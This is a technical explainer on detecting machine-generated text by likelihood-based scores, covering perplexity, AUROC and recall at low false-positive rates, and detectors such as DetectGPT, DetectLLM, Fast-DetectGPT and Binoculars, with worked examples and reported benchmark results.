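# Detecting model-generated content by how easily a model reconstructs it

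## Likelihood, perplexity and how detectors are scored

Detecting machine-generated content means deciding, from a text or an image alone, whether a person or a generative model made it. Teachers, publishers, social media platforms and developers who assemble training data for new models all want to know this. The company that makes a model can help by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical mark, to everything the model produces. Without a watermark, detectors have to rely on traces that the generation process itself leaves. Generative models tend to assign their own output a high probability, and to restore or rebuild it with smaller errors than they make on human work. One family of detectors measures this difference. The oldest and simplest of them measure how well a language model can predict a text.

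### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts them one at a time. At each position it assigns a number to every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax divides the exponential of a token's number by the sum of the exponentials of all the numbers (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*). To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. To score an existing text, it runs the same computation but reads off the probability of the token that actually comes next instead of drawing one.

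Take the sentence "She made a cup of tea", and start scoring after "She made". With made-up probabilities, the result might look like this:

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | −0.92 | 1 |
| cup | 0.1 | −2.30 | 3 |
| of | 0.9 | −0.11 | 1 |
| tea | 0.6 | −0.51 | 1 |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.0216, the model's probability for the whole continuation. For a page of text this product becomes extremely small, so researchers add the logarithms instead. The sum, −3.84, is the log-likelihood, and the average is −0.96 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average with its sign flipped. Here it is about 2.6, which means the continuation was as hard to predict as a series of picks among 2.6 equally likely tokens. Replacing just one of the four tokens, "tea", with "soup", which has a probability of 0.01, nearly triples the perplexity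 to 7.3.

Rank is a token's place in the list of candidates, with the most probable token at 1. It doesn't show how much more probable the top candidate is than the others. Predictive entropy describes the position and is the same whichever token appears there. A token's surprise is its negative log-probability, and entropy is the average surprise over all candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the only candidates after "She made a cup of" are "tea" (0.6), "coffee" (0.3), "cocoa" (0.09) and "soup" (0.01). The entropy is then 0.93. "Tea" has a below-average surprise of 0.51, while the surprise of "soup" is far above average at 4.61.

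### Why sampled text is easier to predict

Training is part of the explanation. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* that training minimises the logarithm of perplexity, so models will probably assign low perplexity to their own outputs. But training can't be the whole explanation, because a model's raw output is sometimes harder to predict than human prose. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, used GPT-2 Large, a version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, to continue the openings of web pages under different rules for picking the next token. They then measured the perplexity of the results with the same model.

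| Text | How the next token comes about | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A person wrote it | 12.38 |
| Pure sampling | Drawn from the full distribution | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, 0.95 | Drawn from the smallest set of top tokens holding 95% of the probability | 13.13 |
| Temperature 0.9 | Drawn after a mild shift of probability towards likely tokens | 10.25 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | Drawn from the 40 likeliest tokens | 6.88 |
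| Greedy | Always the likeliest token | 1.50 |

Text sampled from a model's full distribution has higher perplexity than human text, so a detector that looks for low perplexity would miss it. The tail of the distribution holds tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. Each is rare, but together they are sampled often enough to make a passage incoherent, and the strange context makes the next tokens harder to predict too. Developers cut off the tail to keep the text coherent, which pushes perplexity below the human level by an amount that depends on how much they cut. With nucleus sampling at 0.95, the average perplexity is close to that of human text, so a perplexity threshold would barely separate the two.

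Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious. Human-written text seldom stays highly probable for long before a less likely, more informative word appears.

Alignment tuning, which trains chat models to follow instructions and match human preferences, also makes their output more predictable. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) compared Llama models before and after tuning by their branching factor, the exponential of average entropy, which measures how many next tokens are plausible at a typical step. Tuning cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of an answer sometimes from 12 to 1.2. With so few plausible tokens, truncating the distribution makes little difference. They also show that for long outputs the average surprise of the tokens converges on the average entropy, so a narrow distribution means low perplexity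 under the model that wrote the text. Consistent with this, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) found that tuning Llama-7B on human feedback made its answers longer, more repetitive and easier to detect. However, computing the branching factor requires the prompt and the model's own probabilities, and detectors often lack both.

### The detectors of 2019

The source model is the one that produced the text, and the scoring model is the one a detector uses to compute probabilities. Detection is white-box when the detector has access to the source model's probabilities, and black-box when it doesn't and has to use another model for scoring.

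*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) is a tool for human readers that colours each word by its rank under a scoring model: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything below. Graphs above the text show the spread of ranks, probabilities and entropies. If generators sample mostly from the most probable words, their text should be mostly green and yellow, and human prose should contain more red and purple. In the test data, human texts used words from outside GPT-2's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated texts did.

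To test the statistics without a human reader, the team took 50 articles from each of six sources. The machine-written sources were GPT-2 under two settings and Heliograf, the Washington Post's automated reporting system. The human sources were children's books, the New York Times and scientific abstracts. The team trained simple classifiers on four sources and tested them on the other two, measuring AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random machine-written item above a random human one, where 0.5 is chance. Average token probability reached 0.71 (±0.25 across the splits), and the four rank bands reached 0.87. Scoring the texts with BERT, which had generated none of them, worked almost as well (0.70 and 0.85), which was early evidence that black-box detection could work.

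Thirty-five students then judged texts in 90 seconds each. Their accuracy rose from 54% without the colours to 72% with them. The coloured round always came second, after a short tutorial, so some of the gain may be practice.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, tested an even simpler method as part of OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. They computed the total probability of a text under the largest GPT-2 and set a threshold on it. They called such methods zero-shot detection because the scoring model gets no extra training for the task. On text that GPT-2 had generated by sampling from its 40 most likely tokens, the threshold was right 83% to 85% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The baseline, a small classifier that counted words and word pairs, did better on this kind of text, with 93% to 97% accuracy depending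 on the size of the generator.

The conditions also made thresholding easier. The detector scored text with the same model that generated it, and the text was produced with top-40 sampling, which roughly halved perplexity relative to human text in Holtzman and colleagues' measurements. When the OpenAI team fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews but kept the original model for scoring, accuracy fell to 76%.

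### The ideal score and its missing half

Formally, a detector chooses between two hypotheses about a text *x*: that it came from the distribution of human writing, or that it came from the model's distribution. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, settles what the best score is. In the wording of *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), the best test at a fixed false-positive rate comes from thresholding the likelihood ratio. Here that ratio is

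Λ(x) = P_model(x) / P_human(x).

The cup of tea example shows what the denominator does. Suppose people continue "She made a cup of" with "tea" 55% of the time and with "soup" 3% of the time. The model's figures were 60% and 1%. "Tea" then has a ratio of 1.09, which is almost no evidence either way, because people write it about as often as the model does. "Soup" has a ratio of 0.33, which is evidence of a human author. A plain likelihood threshold would count "tea" as evidence of a model, because it omits the denominator and so in effect treats every text as equally probable under human writing. It therefore tends to flag human-written clichés, legal formulas and recipe instructions as model-generated.

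Nobody has P_human, so detectors need a substitute for it. In *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) sort many detectors by the substitute they use. Some use an outside reference, such as a second language model. Others generate variations of the text and use their average likelihood. DetectGPT, for example, compares a passage with slightly altered versions of it. Koike and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the same ratio is the best score for testing whether a text was in a model's training data.

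It is also difficult to treat human writing as a single distribution. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, model it as a class of distributions, with different members for different writers or styles, and judge a test by its error on the one where it performs worst. That error can be much higher than the error for the average writer. Hans and colleagues cite a study in which commercial detectors flagged 48% to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written.

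### AUROC, recall and base rates

A detector gives each text a score and flags the text if the score is above a chosen threshold. Each threshold has a false-positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly flagged, and a recall, the share of machine texts correctly flagged. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives a curve, and AUROC is the area under it.

The overlap between human and machine writing limits the AUROC a detector can reach. Ghosal and colleagues report an upper bound of 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the human and machine text distributions give to any one event. At a TV of 0.2, no detector can exceed 0.68. Longer texts or more samples from the same author raise the bound, because small differences add up.

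AUROC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, including many that no one would use. Suppose a tenth of the human texts are boilerplate and score higher than every machine text, while the machine texts all outscore the other nine tenths. AUROC is then 0.90. But if the false-positive rate can be at most 5%, the threshold has to exclude at least half the boilerplate, which puts it above every machine text, and recall is zero. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) criticizes AUROC more generally for giving regions with high false-positive rates the same weight as usable ones, and proposes a version whose weights fall by half by the time the false-positive rate reaches 5%.

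Something close to the boilerplate case occurs in real data. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the plain log-likelihood score on three recent benchmarks of unedited text, using the open model Falcon-7B as scorer. On HART, one of the benchmarks, it had an AUROC of 0.758 but caught only 15.2% of machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate. A related score, which divides average surprise by average log-rank, had an AUROC of 0.813 and caught 49.0%. The two scores therefore differed by only 0.055 in AUROC but by about 34 percentage points in the share of machine texts caught. Across the three benchmarks, the log-likelihood score had an average AUROC of 0.581 and caught an average of 10.9% of machine texts at the same false-positive rate. On one benchmark its AUROC was below chance, so human texts tended to look *more* predictable than machine ones.

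Log-likelihood works better when the source model computes it. In Li and colleagues' white-box tests on clean text from three open models, log-likelihood detected 62.6% of the generated texts at a target false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 70.7% for average rank and 23.4% for entropy alone. Tang and colleagues' benchmarks used different texts, so the gap between the two sets of results is only a rough guide to the value of white-box access.

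For these reasons researchers increasingly report recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate. The rate differs between papers, so a recall figure means little without it. Tang and colleagues use 5%, Perrone and Romano (2026) use 1% in *ARB*, and Hans and colleagues go down to 0.01%. Hans and colleagues also note that AUROC often has no correlation with recall at false-positive rates below 1%.

How far a teacher or an editor can trust a flag depends on how common machine text is, as well as on the detector's recall and false-positive rate. If 100 of 1,000 documents are machine-written, a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 80 machine texts and 45 of the 900 human ones, so 36% of the flagged documents are human-written. At the same recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it flags nine human texts, about a tenth of the total flagged. With the log-likelihood score's recall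 on HART and a 5% false-positive rate, about 15 flags would be correct and 45 would be false, an error rate of about 75% among flagged documents.

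## DetectGPT: comparing a passage with slightly altered versions

A plain likelihood threshold tends to flag predictable human writing, such as recipes. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed DetectGPT, which compares each passage with slightly reworded versions of itself. They expected rewording to lower the probability a model assigns to its own text, and to raise or lower the probability it assigns to human text about equally often. For most of 2023, DetectGPT was the zero-shot detector that other researchers tried to outperform.

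### Computing the score

DetectGPT needs two models. The source model computes log-likelihoods, and a mask-filling model, usually T5, replaces missing words. The procedure has six steps:

1. Mask randomly chosen two-word spans until the masks cover 15% of the passage's words.
2. Let T5 fill the gaps, which gives a passage with slightly different wording and roughly the same meaning.
3. Go back to the original and repeat, up to 100 times.
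4. Score the original and all the altered versions with the source model.
5. Subtract the altered versions' mean log-likelihood from the original's.
6. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-likelihoods, and flag the passage if the quotient is above a threshold.

Step 5 estimates what Mitchell and colleagues call the perturbation discrepancy,

d(x) = log p(x) − E[log p(x̃)],

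where p is the source model's probability, x̃ is an altered version of the passage x, and E is the average over all the versions T5 might produce. Step 6 typically adds about 0.02 to the AUROC.

The table below works through the steps with five altered versions and made-up log-likelihoods per token.

| | Model-written story | Human-written recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.40 | −2.25 |
| Altered version 1 | −2.62 | −2.21 |
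| Altered version 2 | −2.55 | −2.34 |
| Altered version 3 | −2.70 | −2.15 |
| Altered version 4 | −2.51 | −2.29 |
| Altered version 5 | −2.58 | −2.36 |
| Mean of altered versions | −2.59 | −2.27 |
| Perturbation discrepancy | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation | 0.073 | 0.089 |
| Normalised score | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The recipe is more predictable than the story, so a likelihood threshold would rank it as more machine-like. But rewording the recipe hardly changes its likelihood, and two of its altered versions are more probable than the original. All five altered versions of the story are less probable than the original, and the story's score is more than ten times as high as the recipe's.

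In Mitchell and colleagues' data, a discrepancy threshold slightly below 0.1 generally separated human text from the output of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model, across four kinds of writing. A single threshold is useful when the detector's user doesn't know in advance what kind of text it will receive.

### The curvature interpretation

The "probability curvature" in the subtitle of *DetectGPT* refers to the shape of log-likelihood, pictured as a landscape in which neighbouring points are texts with similar meanings. Model-written text should lie near a peak, where every direction leads down, while human text should lie on a slope, with some neighbours higher and some lower.

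In a space with many dimensions, the second derivatives of a function f form a matrix called the Hessian, H. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, adds up the curvature along all the axes and is negative at a peak. Hutchinson's trace estimator gives the trace without computing the whole matrix. It uses a random vector z with independent components, each with mean zero and variance one. In the expansion of zᵀHz, products of two different components average to zero and squares average to one, so only the diagonal remains:

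tr(H) = E[zᵀHz].

The term zᵀHz is the second derivative in the direction z. A finite difference approximates it from the function's values at x and at two points on either side:

zᵀHz ≈ [f(x + hz) + f(x − hz) − 2f(x)] / h².

Now set the step h to one and suppose that z and −z are equally likely. The two outer terms then have the same average, and the formula simplifies to

−tr(H)/2 ≈ f(x) − E[f(x + z)].

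If f is the log-likelihood and x + z is an altered version of the passage, the right-hand side is the perturbation discrepancy. A large discrepancy therefore indicates strongly negative curvature.

All of the derivation's assumptions are doubtful for text. The derivation requires a continuous space, and text is discrete. Mitchell and colleagues respond that T5 in effect picks a nearby point in a space of meanings and then puts it into words. But people can word one meaning in many ways, with different log-likelihoods, so the log-likelihood has no single value at such a point. Mitchell and colleagues support their interpretation by noting that larger versions of T5 improve detection and that filling the gaps with random words works badly. Those results show that the alterations have to be fluent, but that could be true without a space of meanings.

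The alterations are also unlikely to be symmetric. T5 fills gaps with words that suit the context, so it will replace "soup" with "tea" in "a cup of soup" more often than the reverse. If the average displacement m isn't zero, a second-order expansion gives

f(x) − E[f(x + z)] ≈ −gᵀm − ½E[zᵀHz],

where g is the gradient, or slope, at x. The score then mixes slope with curvature. For unusual human wording the drift is probably uphill, which lowers the score and helps the detector, but for a different reason than the one in the derivation.

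A finite difference estimates curvature accurately only if the function is close to quadratic over the length of the step. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) applies Hutchinson's estimator to a network's loss as a function of continuous inputs, using a step of 0.001, and reports stable results for steps up to 0.1. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) estimates curvature by fitting a quadratic within 0.05 of a point, and warns that users must choose a range where the quadratic approximation holds. In DetectGPT, a step of size one replaces about 15% of the words, and no step can be smaller than one token.

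In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues tested different step sizes by varying the share of masked tokens. Detection improved fairly steadily as they reduced the share from 90% to 2%, then worsened at 1%, probably because T5 sometimes put the original words back. They point out that the score technically estimates local optimality, meaning how much more probable a text is than its neighbours. This description fits what the algorithm computes without the assumptions about smoothness or symmetry.

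Koike and colleagues connect the score to the likelihood ratio instead, with the altered versions standing in for the missing probability under human writing:

P_human(x) ≈ E[P_model(x̃)].

The average covers several wordings of the same content, so it evens out the model's preference for any one of them. If people's preferences among those wordings are weaker than the model's, the average should be closer to the human probability than the model's probability for the original is. Mitchell and colleagues similarly describe a model's bias towards particular phrasings as an implicit watermark. The discrepancy only approximates the log of the likelihood ratio, because DetectGPT averages log-probabilities rather than probabilities. An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so the discrepancy is at least as large as the log-ratio computed from averaged probabilities.

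This second interpretation explains why the recipe gets a low score, and it also suggests that the method should fail on proverbs and famous quotations. Almost any change to one makes it much less probable, so the discrepancy is large even though a person wrote the text. Human writers also strongly prefer the original wording, but an average over altered versions can't reflect that.

### Results on base models

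The main experiments used news articles from XSum, Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD and stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of Reddit posts. Mitchell and colleagues gave a model the first 30 tokens of each human text and sampled a continuation from its full distribution. They tested five open models, from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. Each test used 500 human-written articles or passages and 500 generated ones. The model that generated the continuations also scored the texts. The table shows AUROC.

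| Dataset | Log-likelihood, five-model average | Log-rank, five-model average | DetectGPT, five-model average | Log-rank, GPT-NeoX | DetectGPT, GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| SQuAD | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| WritingPrompts | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

DetectGPT had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The gain was largest on news, where the chance of scoring a human article as more machine-like than a machine-written one fell from 13% with log-rank to 3%. On stories, the simple scores already worked well. AUROC doesn't measure how much machine-written text the method would catch at a low false-positive rate.

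The SQuAD result worsened as the source models grew, from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.90 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 0.79 for GPT-NeoX. This may be partly because the larger models memorised some of the human-written passages. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were trained on the Pile, a text collection that includes Wikipedia, and a memorised Wikipedia paragraph would be more probable than its altered versions, as the model's own output is. Mireshghallah and colleagues note that the same comparison can identify a model's training data, and that this is easier with larger models.

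Mitchell and colleagues also tested two commercial models with 175 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 Jumbo. Both companies' interfaces returned the log-probabilities of a text but not the full distribution over next tokens, which ruled out rank and entropy scores. With 150 examples from each of three datasets, DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for log-likelihood. The larger of two detectors that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output averaged 0.82. It did better than DetectGPT on news and stories but worse on answers to biomedical questions, where it scored 0.71 for GPT-3 and 0.64 for Jurassic-2, compared with DetectGPT's 0.84 and 0.77. The trained detectors also failed on German news, while DetectGPT, using a multilingual T5, did about as well as on English.

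### The altered versions

More altered versions give a better estimate of the average, and in Mitchell and colleagues' tests accuracy improved up to about 100 versions. In the tests in *DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023), the quality of the mask-filling model mattered more than the number of versions. With T5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.867 with 10 altered versions and 0.921 with 100. With the smaller T5-large, it was 0.779 with 10 and 0.845 with 100, so T5-large with 100 versions did worse than T5-3B with 10.

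Mireshghallah and colleagues looked at the scores to find out why. T5-small, with 60 million parameters, writes clumsy replacements that lower the likelihood of any passage. This raises the scores of both human and machine text and closes the gap between them. A mask-filler that writes poorly in a specialised field would have the same effect, and Mitchell and colleagues suspect this is why DetectGPT did worse on biomedical answers than on other text. Long passages may cause a different problem, since T5 can fail to keep track of the gaps when it has to fill more than about 20 at once.

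### Lower temperatures and newer models

Mitchell and colleagues' main results depended on sampling from the full distribution, where simple scores are at their weakest. When Su and colleagues lowered the temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely still, log-likelihood overtook DetectGPT. Averaged over four models and the same three datasets, the AUROCs were:

| Temperature | Log-likelihood | DetectGPT |
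|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.815 | 0.890 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| 0.7 | 0.970 | 0.903 |
| 0.5 | 0.987 | 0.861 |

DetectGPT also did badly on one of the newer models in their study, even when it used the source model's own probabilities. On Wikipedia paragraphs, its AUROC was 0.47 for Llama-13B, slightly worse than chance, and 0.91 for OPT-13B, a model of the same size. Log-likelihood did even worse on Llama-13B, at 0.43, because the human paragraphs were generally more predictable to Llama than its own samples. Holtzman and colleagues had found the same pattern with GPT-2 and web pages. Miao, Gao and colleagues (2023) confirmed DetectGPT's weakness on Llama models in *Efficient Detection of LLM-generated Texts with a Bayesian Surrogate Model*. Even with 200 queries per passage, its AUROC on news was 0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.58 for the 13-billion one.

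On text from chat models, plain log-likelihood outperformed DetectGPT, reversing the original ranking. Koike and colleagues tested white-box detection on eight kinds of text, from abstracts to poetry. For MPT-30B-Chat, log-likelihood averaged an AUROC of 0.99 and DetectGPT 0.67. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, the averages were 0.99 and 0.89. They ran DetectGPT with T5-large and masked 30% of the text, which probably put it at a disadvantage, but even a well-tuned DetectGPT would have had almost no room to improve on 0.99. Alignment tuning concentrates probability on a few tokens, so for text from these models, correcting for how predictable the subject is adds little, provided the detector uses probabilities from the model that generated the text.

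### DetectLLM: using token ranks

Su and colleagues replaced log-likelihood with log-rank, the logarithm of a token's rank. Their normalised perturbed log-rank, NPR, uses the same altered versions as DetectGPT but divides where DetectGPT subtracts:

NPR(x) = average log-rank of the altered versions / log-rank of the original.

If rewording raises the average log-rank of a machine-written passage from 0.8 to 1.2, NPR is 1.5. For a human passage whose average rises from 1.4 to 1.5, NPR is about 1.07.

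The tests covered seven models on the same three datasets, with 300 pairs of texts per test and 50 altered versions of each text. NPR had a higher average AUROC than DetectGPT on all three datasets: 0.937 against 0.928 on news, 0.870 against 0.849 on Wikipedia and 0.972 against 0.949 on stories. On Wikipedia and stories, NPR with about 10 altered versions matched DetectGPT with around 100. NPR still had trouble with Llama, with an AUROC of 0.49 for Llama-13B on Wikipedia.

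Their other score, the log-likelihood log-rank ratio or LRR, needs no altered versions at all. It is the score that did better than log-likelihood in Tang and colleagues' comparison on HART:

LRR(x) = −Σ log p(xᵢ) / Σ log r(xᵢ),

where r(xᵢ) is the rank of the i-th token. In the earlier example, "a cup of tea" has a total surprise of 3.84. Only "cup" is outside first place, so the log-ranks add up to log 3, or 1.10, and LRR is 3.5. Replacing "tea" with the fourth-ranked "soup" raises the surprise to 7.93 and the log-ranks to 2.48, and LRR falls to 3.2. A first-ranked token adds nothing to the denominator, but it still adds to the numerator unless the model was certain of it. Text made up mostly of first choices therefore tends to have a high LRR.

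On Wikipedia, LRR's average AUROC of 0.892 was higher than either perturbation method's, and LRR was also the best of the three on Llama-13B, at 0.69. On news it was well behind them, at 0.860. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reran the methods in *Fast-DetectGPT* on the five models from the original DetectGPT study. NPR averaged 0.965, DetectGPT 0.955 and LRR 0.930. A second team therefore also found a small advantage for NPR, and LRR came fairly close with a small fraction of the computation.

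### Cost and access to the source model

With n altered versions, DetectGPT takes about n·t_p + (n + 1)·t_m seconds per passage, where t_p is the time to make an altered version and t_m the time to score one text. Su and colleagues measured a t_p of 0.10 seconds with T5-3B and a t_m of 0.06 seconds with the largest GPT-2. At 100 versions, DetectGPT takes about 16 seconds, against 0.06 for plain log-likelihood. Bao and colleagues explain that the scoring model has to process each version again because changing 15% of the words changes the context of nearly everything after the first replacement. Their run of DetectGPT on news text from the five models took about 22 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

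Miao and colleagues tried to reduce the number of queries to the source model. Altered versions of a passage share most of their words, so the source model scores only a few of them, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between known points, estimates the rest from their similarity. The Gaussian process also gives an uncertainty for each estimate, and the source model next scores the version with the least certain one. On news generated by the 7-billion-parameter Llama, this method had an AUROC of 0.86 with three queries, compared with 0.71 for DetectGPT with 200. This is odd because the method is meant to approximate DetectGPT's average, so it should match the full calculation at best. The interpolation must also be improving the score in some way.

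Bao and colleagues dropped the rewritten passages and compared each token with alternatives in its original context, which made detection about 340 times faster. Tang and colleagues (2026) leave the passage unchanged and alter the context instead. At each position they compare p, the scoring model's distribution with the full context, with q, its distribution when some of the earlier text is missing. Their score for the token x is

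log [p(x)/q(x)] − KL(p‖q),

where the KL divergence is the gain in log-probability that the model expects on average from the restored context. If the tokens really come from p, the scores average zero. This needs no mask-filling model, so clumsy replacements can't distort the result.

DetectGPT also assumes that its user knows which model might have written a text and can obtain that model's log-probabilities. ChatGPT's interface didn't provide them, and AUROC fell when Mitchell and colleagues scored text with a different model from the one that wrote it. They suggested combining several scoring models, an approach that *Applying Ensemble Methods to Model-Agnostic Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2024) pursued. Some commercial models reveal only part of their next-token distribution. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing probabilities so that white-box detectors can still use those models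 for scoring.

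## Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars: measuring surprise against what the model expects

Detectors usually see a text without the prompt that led to it. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem, after a paragraph GPT-4 wrote when asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Words like "capybara" and "black holes" are easy to predict from the prompt but make a strange combination without it, so a perplexity threshold would tend to classify the paragraph as human. Other prompts have the opposite effect. After "1, 2, 3," the continuation "4, 5, 6" is easy to predict whether a person or a model writes it.

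Falcon, the open model they used for scoring, gave the paragraph a perplexity score of 2.20, which they describe as well above average for both human and machine text. This figure is almost certainly the logarithm of a perplexity of about 9, because a plain perplexity of 2.20 would be exceptionally low. DetectGPT narrowly misclassified the paragraph as human, scoring it 0.14 against a threshold of 0.17. GPTZero, a commercial detector, estimated a 49.71% chance that a machine wrote it.

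Binoculars, Hans and colleagues' detector, divides the surprise of the actual tokens by the surprise expected from a model's predictions at the same positions. It flags any text that scores below 0.901 as machine-written, and the paragraph scored 0.73. The actual surprise was 2.20 per token, so the expected surprise was about 3.0. The odd subject made the next word hard to predict, but GPT-4's choices were still more predictable than expected in those contexts.

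This doesn't fully make up for the missing prompt. The first "capybara" still counts as evidence of a human author, because nothing before it raises the probability that the scoring model assigns to the word. After that, the word is part of the context and affects both the expected and the actual surprise.

### Fast-DetectGPT's score

Fast-DetectGPT makes the same comparison by subtraction. Bao and colleagues draw 10,000 alternatives to each token from a sampling model and look up their log-probabilities under the scoring model. The alternatives are never added to the context, so one pass over the passage gives all the probabilities. Summing over the whole vocabulary instead of sampling gives the exact averages, runs about 10% faster, and has nearly the same accuracy.

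Suppose one model does both jobs, and let pⱼ(v) be the probability it gives to token v at position j, after the passage's actual text up to that point. The expected log-likelihood of the passage is

μ = Σⱼ μⱼ, where μⱼ = Σᵥ pⱼ(v) log pⱼ(v),

and its variance is

σ² = Σⱼ [Σᵥ pⱼ(v) (log pⱼ(v))² − μⱼ²].

The score is the distance between the actual and the expected log-likelihood, in standard deviations:

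d(x) = [log p(x) − μ] / σ.

Each μⱼ is the negative of the predictive entropy at position j, so subtracting μ adds the total entropy, and the numerator is the log-likelihood plus the total entropy. After "She made a cup of", the entropy was 0.93 and "tea" had a surprise of 0.51, so "tea" adds 0.42 to the numerator. "Soup" had a surprise of 4.61, so it subtracts 3.68.

In Bao and colleagues' tests on five open models, entropy alone had an average AUROC of 0.505, which is about chance. Log-likelihood alone reached 0.868, and the combined score reached 0.989. Some positions in a text are much harder to predict than others, whoever is writing, and adding entropy removes part of that variation from the score. In news articles by ChatGPT, it cut the standard deviation of the token scores from 2.19 to 1.63. Dividing by σ added only about 0.002 to the AUROC.

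Bao and colleagues call the score conditional probability curvature, but it is a z-score. It does not require the smoothness and symmetry assumptions behind DetectGPT's curvature interpretation.

When the source model scored the text, Fast-DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.9887 across the five models and three datasets, compared with 0.9554 for DetectGPT. It took 233 seconds on the news texts, while DetectGPT took 79,113. On Llama-13B's Wikipedia paragraphs, Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.87, while DetectGPT was close to chance at 0.52.

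For text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, Bao and colleagues had to use other models: GPT-J for sampling and GPT-Neo-2.7B for scoring. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.91 for GPT-4, compared with 0.94 and 0.82 for log-likelihood under the same scoring model. Subtracting the expected value therefore helped far more on GPT-4's text. On stories, Fast-DetectGPT detected 87% of ChatGPT's output at a 1% false-positive rate, but detecting 89% of GPT-4's required a false-positive rate of nearly 10%.

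### A toy passage

If the model has three candidates at every token of a 100-token passage, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected log-likelihood is −80.2 and the standard deviation is 7.0. The score then depends only on how often the writer picks each candidate.

| Times the writer picks the 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 tokens | Log-likelihood | Actual minus expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
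| 100, 0, 0 | −35.7 | +44.5 | +6.3 |
| 70, 20, 10 | −80.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50, 30, 20 | −112.2 | −32.0 | −4.5 |

The score is far above zero for a writer who always picks the most likely token and far below zero for one who often picks less likely tokens. The middle row shows the average counts that would come from sampling the model's full distribution at temperature 1.

This result doesn't depend on the toy numbers. If the token at position j is drawn from pⱼ, its expected log-probability is μⱼ by definition, so its expected contribution to the numerator is zero. The expected sum is therefore also zero, and text sampled at temperature 1 from the scoring model has an expected score of about zero. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) similarly proves that, for long texts, the log-perplexity of a model's own output is, with high probability, close to the average entropy of its predictions.

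The score also depends on length. The numerator grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but σ grows only with the square root of that number. With 400 tokens in the same proportions, the top-token passage would score +12.7 and the last passage −9.1. This is one reason long passages are easier to classify, and why a threshold chosen on long passages will miss more machine text among short ones.

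### Why machine text scored 3

Bao and colleagues report that machine-written passages typically score around 3 and human ones close to 0. They attribute this to models favouring high-probability tokens, while individual writers choose words for their meaning. But sampling at temperature 1 can't favour those tokens more than the model's own distribution does, because it picks each token with exactly the probability that distribution assigns. So if the source model is also the scorer, and a passage scores around 3, something else must have shifted the choices towards likely tokens.

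Two causes are clear for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Bao and colleagues set the temperature to 0.8, and alignment tuning had already made both models' output more predictable. In the toy passage, a temperature of 0.8 raises the top token's probability from 70% to 77%, which makes the expected score 1.6 for 100 tokens and 3.2 for 400. Truncation has a similar effect. If the program never picks the least likely of the three tokens, the expected score for 100 tokens is 2.4.

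Bao and colleagues don't give the sampling settings for the open models in their main tests, but the results resemble those of top-k sampling with k somewhat above 40. Log-likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.868 in the main tests, compared with 0.895 when they sampled from the 40 most likely tokens and 0.923 when they sampled from the 30 most likely. Untruncated sampling fits poorly, since Holtzman and colleagues found that it made GPT-2's text less predictable than human writing, which would put the AUROC of log-likelihood below 0.5.

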